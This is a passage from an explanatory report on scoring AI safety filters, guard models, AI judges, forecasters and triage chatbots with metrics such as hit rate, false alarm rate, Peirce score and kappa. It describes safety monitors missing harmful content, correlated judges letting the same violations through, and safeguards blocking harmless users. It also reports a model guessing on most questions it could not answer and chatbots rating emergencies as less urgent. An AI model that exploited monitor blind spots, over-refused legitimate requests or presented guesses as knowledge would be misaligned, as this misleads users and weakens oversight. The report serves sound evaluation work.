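Qwen Guard's first place also depends on how Harsh and colleagues treated one of its labels. The model can answer "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and they counted "controversial" as unsafe. Counting it as safe would have raised the threshold for flagging content. The hit rate would have fallen from 84% to 47%, and Qwen Guard would have ranked tenth. But its false alarm rate would also have fallen, from 46% to 7%, and its Peirce score would have risen slightly, to 0.40.

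Harsh and colleagues justify the lower threshold by the extra harmful content it catches. This is reasonable on their test set, where the lower threshold adds fewer false alarms than hits. Among the million requests, the same change would catch 37 more harmful ones and block about 390,000 more harmless ones, which is more than 10,000 false alarms for each extra hit.

The stricter version of Qwen Guard also allows a fairer comparison with GPT-OSS Safeguard, OpenAI's downloadable guard, because both have a false alarm rate of about 7%. Qwen Guard catches 47% of harmful prompts, while GPT-OSS Safeguard catches 25%. Harsh and colleagues describe the low hit rates of some guards as "conservative behavior", meaning a reluctance to flag. That doesn't fully explain this gap, since the two guards raise false alarms at about the same rate.

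These false alarm rates are probably higher than ordinary users would experience. The prompts labeled harmless come from a collection of web text that software had scored for toxicity from 0 to 1, and Harsh and colleagues counted anything above 0.5 as harmful. About four in five of the prompts labeled harmless scored between 0.3 and 0.5, and more than half of all the prompts from this source were within 0.1 of the cutoff. Many of the apparent mistakes may therefore be disagreements about borderline text.

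Moving the cutoff also changes the base rate. Harsh and colleagues tried five cutoffs and support their choice of 0.5 by saying that F1 was highest there, but in their own results for the top five guards, F1 was highest at 0.4. At that cutoff, 79% of the prompts count as harmful, and a guard that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of 0.88, higher than that of any of the 14 guards.

The hit rates are still useful for finding gaps. For instance, the guards caught an average of 78% of prompts about suicide and self-harm but only 43% of threats. A developer could use that difference to decide what to work on next, provided the false alarm rate didn't rise to match.

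### What developers publish

Developers vary in how much they report about missed cases and false alarms. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card reports that the company's monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases in a deliberately difficult test. The section with these results gives no false alarm rate. The card also says that the new cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before and can get in the way of legitimate users. The increase could come from more correct detections, more false alarms or both. OpenAI lets users retry a prompt on a less capable model, which makes each false alarm less disruptive but doesn't show how many there are.

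By contrast, the card reports the model's own refusal results for both harmful and harmless requests. In biology, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a safe response to 94.3% of the most severe requests and avoided unnecessary refusals on 98.9% of harmless ones.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives enough detail to show how a headline figure can hide a filter's misses. OpenAI used prompts designed to produce forbidden images and measured "safe output", the share of all images that either followed the rules or would have been blocked by a filter.

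| Mode | Images | Forbidden images | Missed by the filters | Filter hit rate | Safe output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | 3,112 | 685 | 27 | 96.1% | 99.1% |
| **Thinking** | 6,944 | 464 | 58 | 87.5% | 99.2% |

Thinking mode has a slightly better headline figure than standard mode because the model produces fewer forbidden images to begin with, even though its filters miss them about three times as often. Without filters, safe output would have been 78.0% in standard mode and 93.3% in thinking mode, a difference OpenAI explains. Safe output is the right figure for judging how often hostile prompts succeed, but it is a poor measure of the filters, which would score 100% if they blocked every image. The card does not report how often they block permitted images.

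OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports performance only as the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against hit rate. The figures date from September 2024 and range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Random scores would give an area about equal to the category's share of the test set, so a category can have a lower area simply because it is rarer. Developers receive a yes-or-no flag for each category, and these areas don't measure how often that flag is wrong.

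OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on GPT-OSS Safeguard gives the smaller version of the model an F1 of 82.9% on one public data set and 79.9% on another. The same model caught 25% of harmful prompts in the comparison of 14 guards. Because precision can't exceed 100%, these F1 scores imply that the model caught at least 71% of harmful content in the first data set and at least 67% in the second. The two evaluations used different prompts, labels and written policies, so neither result disproves the other. But a buyer who saw only the F1 scores couldn't tell whether the model missed almost nothing or nearly a third of harmful content.

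Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a filter refused 0.05% of the company's real traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. This rate counts correct refusals as well as false alarms, so when harmful requests are rare it is roughly an upper limit on the false alarm rate. Among the million requests, 0.05% would be 500 refusals, far fewer than the first filter's 10,089 flags. Even if those refusals included all 100 harmful requests, the other 400 would be mistakes.

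The rate at which safeguards are triggered also depends on whether it is measured per request or per session. According to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, Anthropic said that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 sometimes caught harmless requests and were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. If a session contained 50 requests and each had an independent 0.1% chance of triggering the safeguards, 4.9% of sessions would be affected, about 50 times the rate per request. The reported figure also includes correct interventions.

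OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots how safely a model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is on legitimate ones. Astra did better than its predecessors on both, so it ranks ahead of them however the two kinds of mistake are weighted. The plot covers the model's own responses, not the filters around it, but developers could present their filters in the same way.

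## AI judges and forecasters: graded scores against verdicts

Researchers increasingly use one language model, known as an AI judge, to decide whether another model's answers in a safety test were safe. AI judges also mark legal arguments, essays and medical advice. Developers usually check a judge by measuring how closely its marks correlate with human marks. But marks often matter only because a verdict, such as pass or fail, depends on them, and two graders whose marks correlate closely can still disagree on many verdicts.

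### Marks and passes

Suppose human graders give eight answers 35, 45, 51, 53, 55, 57, 65 and 75 points, and the pass mark is 50. A judge that scores every answer 8 points lower correlates perfectly with the humans, because correlation ignores a constant difference. But the judge passes only two answers, while the humans pass six. They agree on half the verdicts, and their kappa (agreement beyond chance, which meteorologists call the Heidke score) is only 0.2.

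Even a judge that marks no higher or lower than humans on average can give many wrong verdicts if its marks scatter widely around theirs. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested this for German law exams. In this benchmark, language models write solutions to legal cases, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini marks them out of 100, with 50 points needed to pass. To check the judge, five reviewers with legal training graded 45 solutions without knowing whether a person, a person using AI or a language model had written them. Each solution had three reviews, and the table compares the judge's mark with their average.

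| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.76 |
| Average difference, judge minus reviewers | −0.01 points |
| Mean absolute error | 10.8 points out of 100 (2.7 grade points out of 18) |
| Kappa for pass or fail | 0.60 |

The judge was neither too strict nor too lenient on average, so its wrong verdicts came from scatter in its individual scores. If its errors followed a normal distribution with that average size, it would fail 36% of solutions that the reviewers gave 55 points, but only 7% of those they gave 70. The number of wrong verdicts depends on how many solutions are close to the pass mark of 50, which neither the correlation nor the mean error measures. Nagl and colleagues also report kappa because a high correlation doesn't guarantee agreement on which solutions pass.

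If the judge and the reviewers each passed half of the solutions, a kappa of 0.60 would mean they gave different verdicts on 9 of the 45. The sample is small, so the 95% interval for kappa would run from roughly 0.37 to 0.83.

Human graders are a weak standard here because the highest and lowest of the three marks for a solution differed by an average of 23.9 points. If the reviewers' marks were normally distributed, a fourth reviewer would differ from the average of the other three by about 13 points, more than the judge did. On these figures, a student near the pass mark would have little reason to prefer a single human grader to the judge.

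The judge looks weaker on solutions written by language models, which the benchmark mainly ranks. When tested as a replacement for individual reviewers, it did well enough to replace three of the five on human-written solutions but none on AI-written ones. There were only 15 AI-written solutions, too few for a firm conclusion, although all five other judges tested also did worse on them.

A ranking by average mark can also differ from a ranking by passes. On 15 of the cases, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had the highest average, 69.3 points, but failed one case. GPT-5.4 averaged 66.6 points and passed all 15.

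### Agreement with and without chance

Many evaluators report how often the judge and the humans gave the same verdict, instead of correlation. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 language models as judges on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons in which human experts chose the better of two chatbot answers or called a tie. The judges agreed with the experts 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas, which correct for agreement expected by chance, were only 0.38 to 0.51. For every judge, raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa.

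Some gap between raw agreement and kappa is unavoidable, because kappa is lower for any imperfect judge. When two verdicts are equally common, kappa is twice the agreement minus 1, so a judge with 85% agreement has a kappa of 0.70, and the 15-point gap equals its error rate.

The gap between agreement and kappa is much larger on MT-Bench, and chance agreement alone can't explain it. If "A", "B" and "tie" were equally common, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, but Norman and colleagues put it near 0.48. This is probably because their agreement figure leaves out comparisons the experts called ties, while their kappa apparently includes them. Suppose the experts preferred A 40 times, preferred B 40 times and called 20 ties, and a judge that never says "tie" was right on 85% of the other 80. The judge would match the experts on 68 of the 100 comparisons, which gives a kappa of about 0.47.

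| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Agreement, leaving out ties | 85% |
| Agreement, including ties | 68% |
| Kappa, including ties | 0.47 |

In this example, 17 points of the gap come from including the ties and 21 from correcting for chance. Balanced labels lower the agreement expected by chance, rather than raising it as Norman and colleagues suggest.

When experts had a preference, most of these judges shared it in more than four cases out of five, so the gap doesn't show that judges are right only half the time or close to guessing. It does show that raw agreement may give no information about how a judge handles ties, which matters to a developer who wants to know whether a new model is better than the old one. The choice of measure also affects the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4 was sixth by raw agreement and thirteenth by kappa.

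Changing the benchmark had a larger effect. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by kappa on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct. Its raw agreement fell from 84% to 66%. Another judge, Qwen 3 8B, gave almost the same verdicts when repeatedly tested on the same JudgeBench pairs, but reversing the order of the two answers changed 37% of its verdicts. These models are no longer the newest, and the tests turned off or limited reasoning where possible, so current judges may do better.

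Kappa can also make a judge look better than it is. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on seven yes-or-no questions about chatbot replies to users with psychosis, such as whether the reply validated a delusion. Asking for a verdict directly avoids choosing a pass mark. Over 448 answers, the best judge had a kappa of 0.75 with the human consensus, close to the 0.80 between the two human raters.

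These kappas combine all seven questions, which can inflate them, just as combining two islands with different climates inflates a weather forecaster's score. A judge could raise its combined kappa just by learning which questions usually have the answer "yes". Reese and colleagues also report agreement for each question, which is more useful to someone who mainly wants to catch replies that validate delusions.

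### Judges that make the same mistakes

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that different AI judges often make the same mistakes, so adding a second judge may not catch the first one's errors. They compared three language models with Jev, a system that gives probabilities for a fixed list of answers without writing any text. When Jev was most confident but wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its wrong answer. About 50% would have done so if their errors had been independent.

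If two judges each miss 10% of violations and their misses are independent, only 1% of violations get past both. If the second judge also misses 96% of the violations the first one misses, 9.6% get past both, so the second judge adds almost no protection. Voting may not help much either. In the psychosis study, the majority verdict of three judges had a kappa of 0.74, slightly lower than that of the best single judge.

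Jev and all three language models also gave lower marks than the human raters on average, on six of the seven sets of material with graded marks. Rao and Callison-Burch note that this could be because the raters followed conventions they never wrote down. Lower marks would turn borderline passes into fails, as in the example with eight answers, and comparing the judges with one another would not reveal this because they all tend to mark low.

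On one set of chatbot answers, giving every answer the same mark matched the human mark 60% of the time, while the three language models matched it only 39% to 55% of the time. Like Gilbert's constant "no", this result is a reason to compare any judge with the best constant answer before trusting its accuracy.

### Comparing models with an imperfect judge

Some developers only want to know which of several models breaks a rule most often, so they don't need every verdict to be right. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that the best judge for this purpose has the highest Peirce score, which they call Youden's J.

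If a model breaks the rule in a share x of its answers, the judge flags a share H of those violations, where H is the hit rate. It also flags a share F of the other answers, where F is the false alarm rate. The rate of violations that the judge measures is therefore

y = Hx + F(1 − x) = F + Jx,

where J = H − F. False alarms raise the measured rate of every model by about the same amount, and the difference between two models shrinks by the factor J.

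Collot and colleagues give an example with 1,000 labeled answers, of which 8.3% were violations.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 63 | 47 |
| Misses | 20 | 36 |
| False alarms | 133 | 69 |
| Correct negatives | 784 | 848 |
| Accuracy | 84.7% | 89.5% |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| J (Peirce score) | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Measured rate of violations | 19.6% | 11.6% |

Judge B scores higher on accuracy and F1, and its measured rate is closer to the true 8.3%. But judge A preserves more of the real difference between models. If two models had true rates of 5% and 15%, A would measure 17.6% and 23.7%, a difference of 6.1 points, while B would measure 10.0% and 14.9%, a difference of 4.9 points. Collot and colleagues recommend reporting balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1)/2 and so ranks judges in the same order as J.

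They also ran 100,000 simulations, each with three judges and five models whose true violation rates were between 1% and 50%. Balanced accuracy picked the judge that ranked the models best in 75.2% of simulations, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The judges' hit rates and false alarm rates were random numbers between 0 and 1, so half of the judges were worse than chance. The results are therefore weaker evidence about which metric is best for choosing between two reasonably good judges.

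A larger difference is easier to detect only if random variation grows proportionally less. The variation in a measured rate y is proportional to √(y(1 − y)), and A's false alarms raise y. At a true rate of 8.3%, the difference A measures is 25% larger than B's, but its random variation is 24% larger, so the two judges are almost equally good at telling models apart. B is better when the true rate is below about 7%. At 1%, A needs 11% more answers from each model than B to detect the same difference. J is therefore a good guide for common behavior but can rank the worse judge higher for rare violations, which often matter most for safety.

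The formula also assumes that the judge has the same error rates for every model, as Collot and colleagues acknowledge. If two models both had a true rate of 1%, but judge A's false alarm rate were two percentage points higher for one of them, their measured rates would differ by about two points. Under the formula, that would look like a real difference of 3.2 points.

The assumption that a judge's error rates are the same for every system is especially doubtful when a verdict comes from a mark. If half of the solutions in the German law test deserved to pass and the judge made both kinds of error equally often, a kappa of 0.60 would mean that it passed 80% of the solutions that deserved to pass and 20% of those that didn't. If those rates were the same for every system, every measured pass rate would fall between 20% and 80%. On the largest set of cases, the measured pass rates ranged from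 4% to 83%. The judge probably makes fewer errors on systems whose solutions are far from the pass mark.

### When each verdict leads to an action

False alarms that affect two models equally cancel out when a developer compares the models' flag rates, but each one still matters if a flag leads to a blocked answer or a suspended account.

On the 1,000 answers above, judge A catches 16 more violations than B and raises 64 more false alarms, or 4 for each extra violation caught. Someone who acts on the flags should prefer A only if a miss is more than 4 times as bad as a false alarm. If violations fell to 0.1% of answers, A would raise about 360 extra false alarms for each extra violation caught, but J would not change, so A would still have the higher J.

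J is therefore unsuitable for choosing a judge whose individual verdicts lead to action, unless the relative harm of misses and false alarms happens to match the base rate. Collot and colleagues warn that a judge with higher balanced accuracy may have lower precision, and they advise checking the hits, misses and false alarms as well.

### Forecasters that score well without being useful

AI forecasters give probabilities for events such as elections and wars, so nobody has to turn their answers into a yes or a no. Evaluators often do so anyway when they report accuracy, which counts any probability of at least 50% as a "yes". Paleka and colleagues object that accuracy doesn't reward honest probabilities, because a forecast of 51% gets the same credit as one of 99%. Accuracy also reveals little about forecasts of events that are very likely or very unlikely.

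They argue that calibration can penalize useful forecasts, using the example of electing a pope from 100 cardinals. One forecaster gives every cardinal a 1% chance. Another gives five front-runners, including the eventual winner, 10% each and the other 95 cardinals 0.5% each. The table adds other scores to their example, including the expected calibration error (ECE). Lower is better for every score except accuracy.

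| Forecaster | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1% for everyone** | 99% | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.056 |
| **Five front-runners** | 99% | 0.010 | 0.0085 | 0.032 |

The second forecaster is clearly more useful, but the two have the same accuracy and the first is better calibrated. Part of the calibration error is bad luck with a small sample. Five forecasts of 10% imply an average of half a success, but the actual number could only be zero or one. Over many papal elections, the second forecaster might be well calibrated too.

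The Brier score ranks these two correctly, but it can mislead when a test mixes rare events with even chances. In another example from Paleka and colleagues, half of the questions have a base rate of 50% and half a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows only the base rate for the other questions scores 0.125. One who knows only the base rate for the rare events but scores a moderately good 0.15 on the others gets about 0.10 overall and ranks first. Reporting the two groups separately would show that the first forecaster never misses a rare event.

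Questions can also depend on one another. Suppose the answers to 100 questions all depend on one election with even odds. An honest forecaster says 50% each time and has a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who picks a winner and answers everything with certainty scores either 0 or 1, which averages 0.5. The gambler is twice as bad on average but beats the honest forecaster half the time. If several gamblers enter and between them back every candidate, one of them will always come first. Paleka and colleagues therefore suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods.

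The way researchers choose questions can create a version of the forecaster's dilemma. To avoid waiting for results, they often test AI systems on past questions whose answers are already known. One data set included "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" Because the deadline is years away, the answer could only be known already if it was "yes." At least 3.8% of the questions in that data set had resolved early like this, and a forecaster could get them right by noticing that the deadline had not passed, without knowing anything about the subject.

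### Answering or admitting ignorance

A language model asked a factual question also makes a yes-or-no decision about whether to answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and second in factual accuracy. But at its highest effort setting, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, instead of declining to answer.

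With a guessing rate of 59%, the share of the model's given answers that are wrong depends on its accuracy. If it answered half of 1,000 questions correctly, it would have given 295 wrong answers and admitted ignorance 205 times, so 37% of the answers it gave would be wrong. If it answered 80% correctly, only 13% would be wrong. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs this share. The difference between it and the guessing rate is similar to the difference between the false alarm ratio and the false alarm rate.

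Artificial Analysis (2026) bases 10% of its overall index on factual accuracy and only 5% on not guessing. If the score for not guessing is 100 minus the guessing rate, replacing all of Astra's wrong answers with "I don't know" would add about 3 points to its index score.

These weights still discourage most guesses. For a model that answers half of the questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest, one more guess would raise the index score only if it had at least a 71% chance of being right. That threshold may be reasonable for everyday questions but too low for questions about drug doses. A user can't tell from Astra's second place whether Astra suits either purpose.

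Guessing rates also depend on the questions. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a guessing rate of 51% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test has since changed, so the newer model's 59% doesn't necessarily mean guessing has become more common.

### Missed emergencies in medical triage

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and an AI system that misjudges the urgency may send home someone who has an emergency. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) compared three chatbots' advice on respiratory symptoms with reference levels of urgency. Each chatbot gave 150 responses, 50 of them to high-risk cases.

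| Model | Weighted kappa, all cases | Exact or acceptable advice, all cases | High-risk cases rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 0.92 | 88.7% | 4 of 50 (8%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.89 | 82.0% | 8 of 50 (16%) |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.84 | 75.3% | 11 of 50 (22%) |

Weighted kappa ranks the chatbots in the same order as their missed high-risk cases do, so anyone choosing by kappa would still have picked the right one. But kappa is a poor guide to how safe each chatbot is. Researchers conventionally call a kappa above 0.80 "almost perfect", and Grok 4.1 scored 0.84 while underestimating more than a fifth of the high-risk cases.

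Weighted kappa gives partial credit for ratings close to the correct level. It also penalizes errors in both directions equally, so rating an emergency one level too low counts as much as rating a minor complaint one level too high. Suppose a test has 50 cases at each of three urgency levels, and the penalty grows with the square of the distance from the correct level, as is common. A system that rated 27 of the 50 emergencies one level too low but got every other case right would have a weighted kappa of 0.84.

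A miss rate that high is plausible. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 cases written by clinicians, varying the details to produce 960 responses. The tool recognized classic emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, but it rated 52% of emergencies too low. It advised some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis or impending respiratory failure to seek evaluation within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. In the three-level example, a system that missed 52% of emergencies and made no other mistakes would have a weighted kappa of 0.85.
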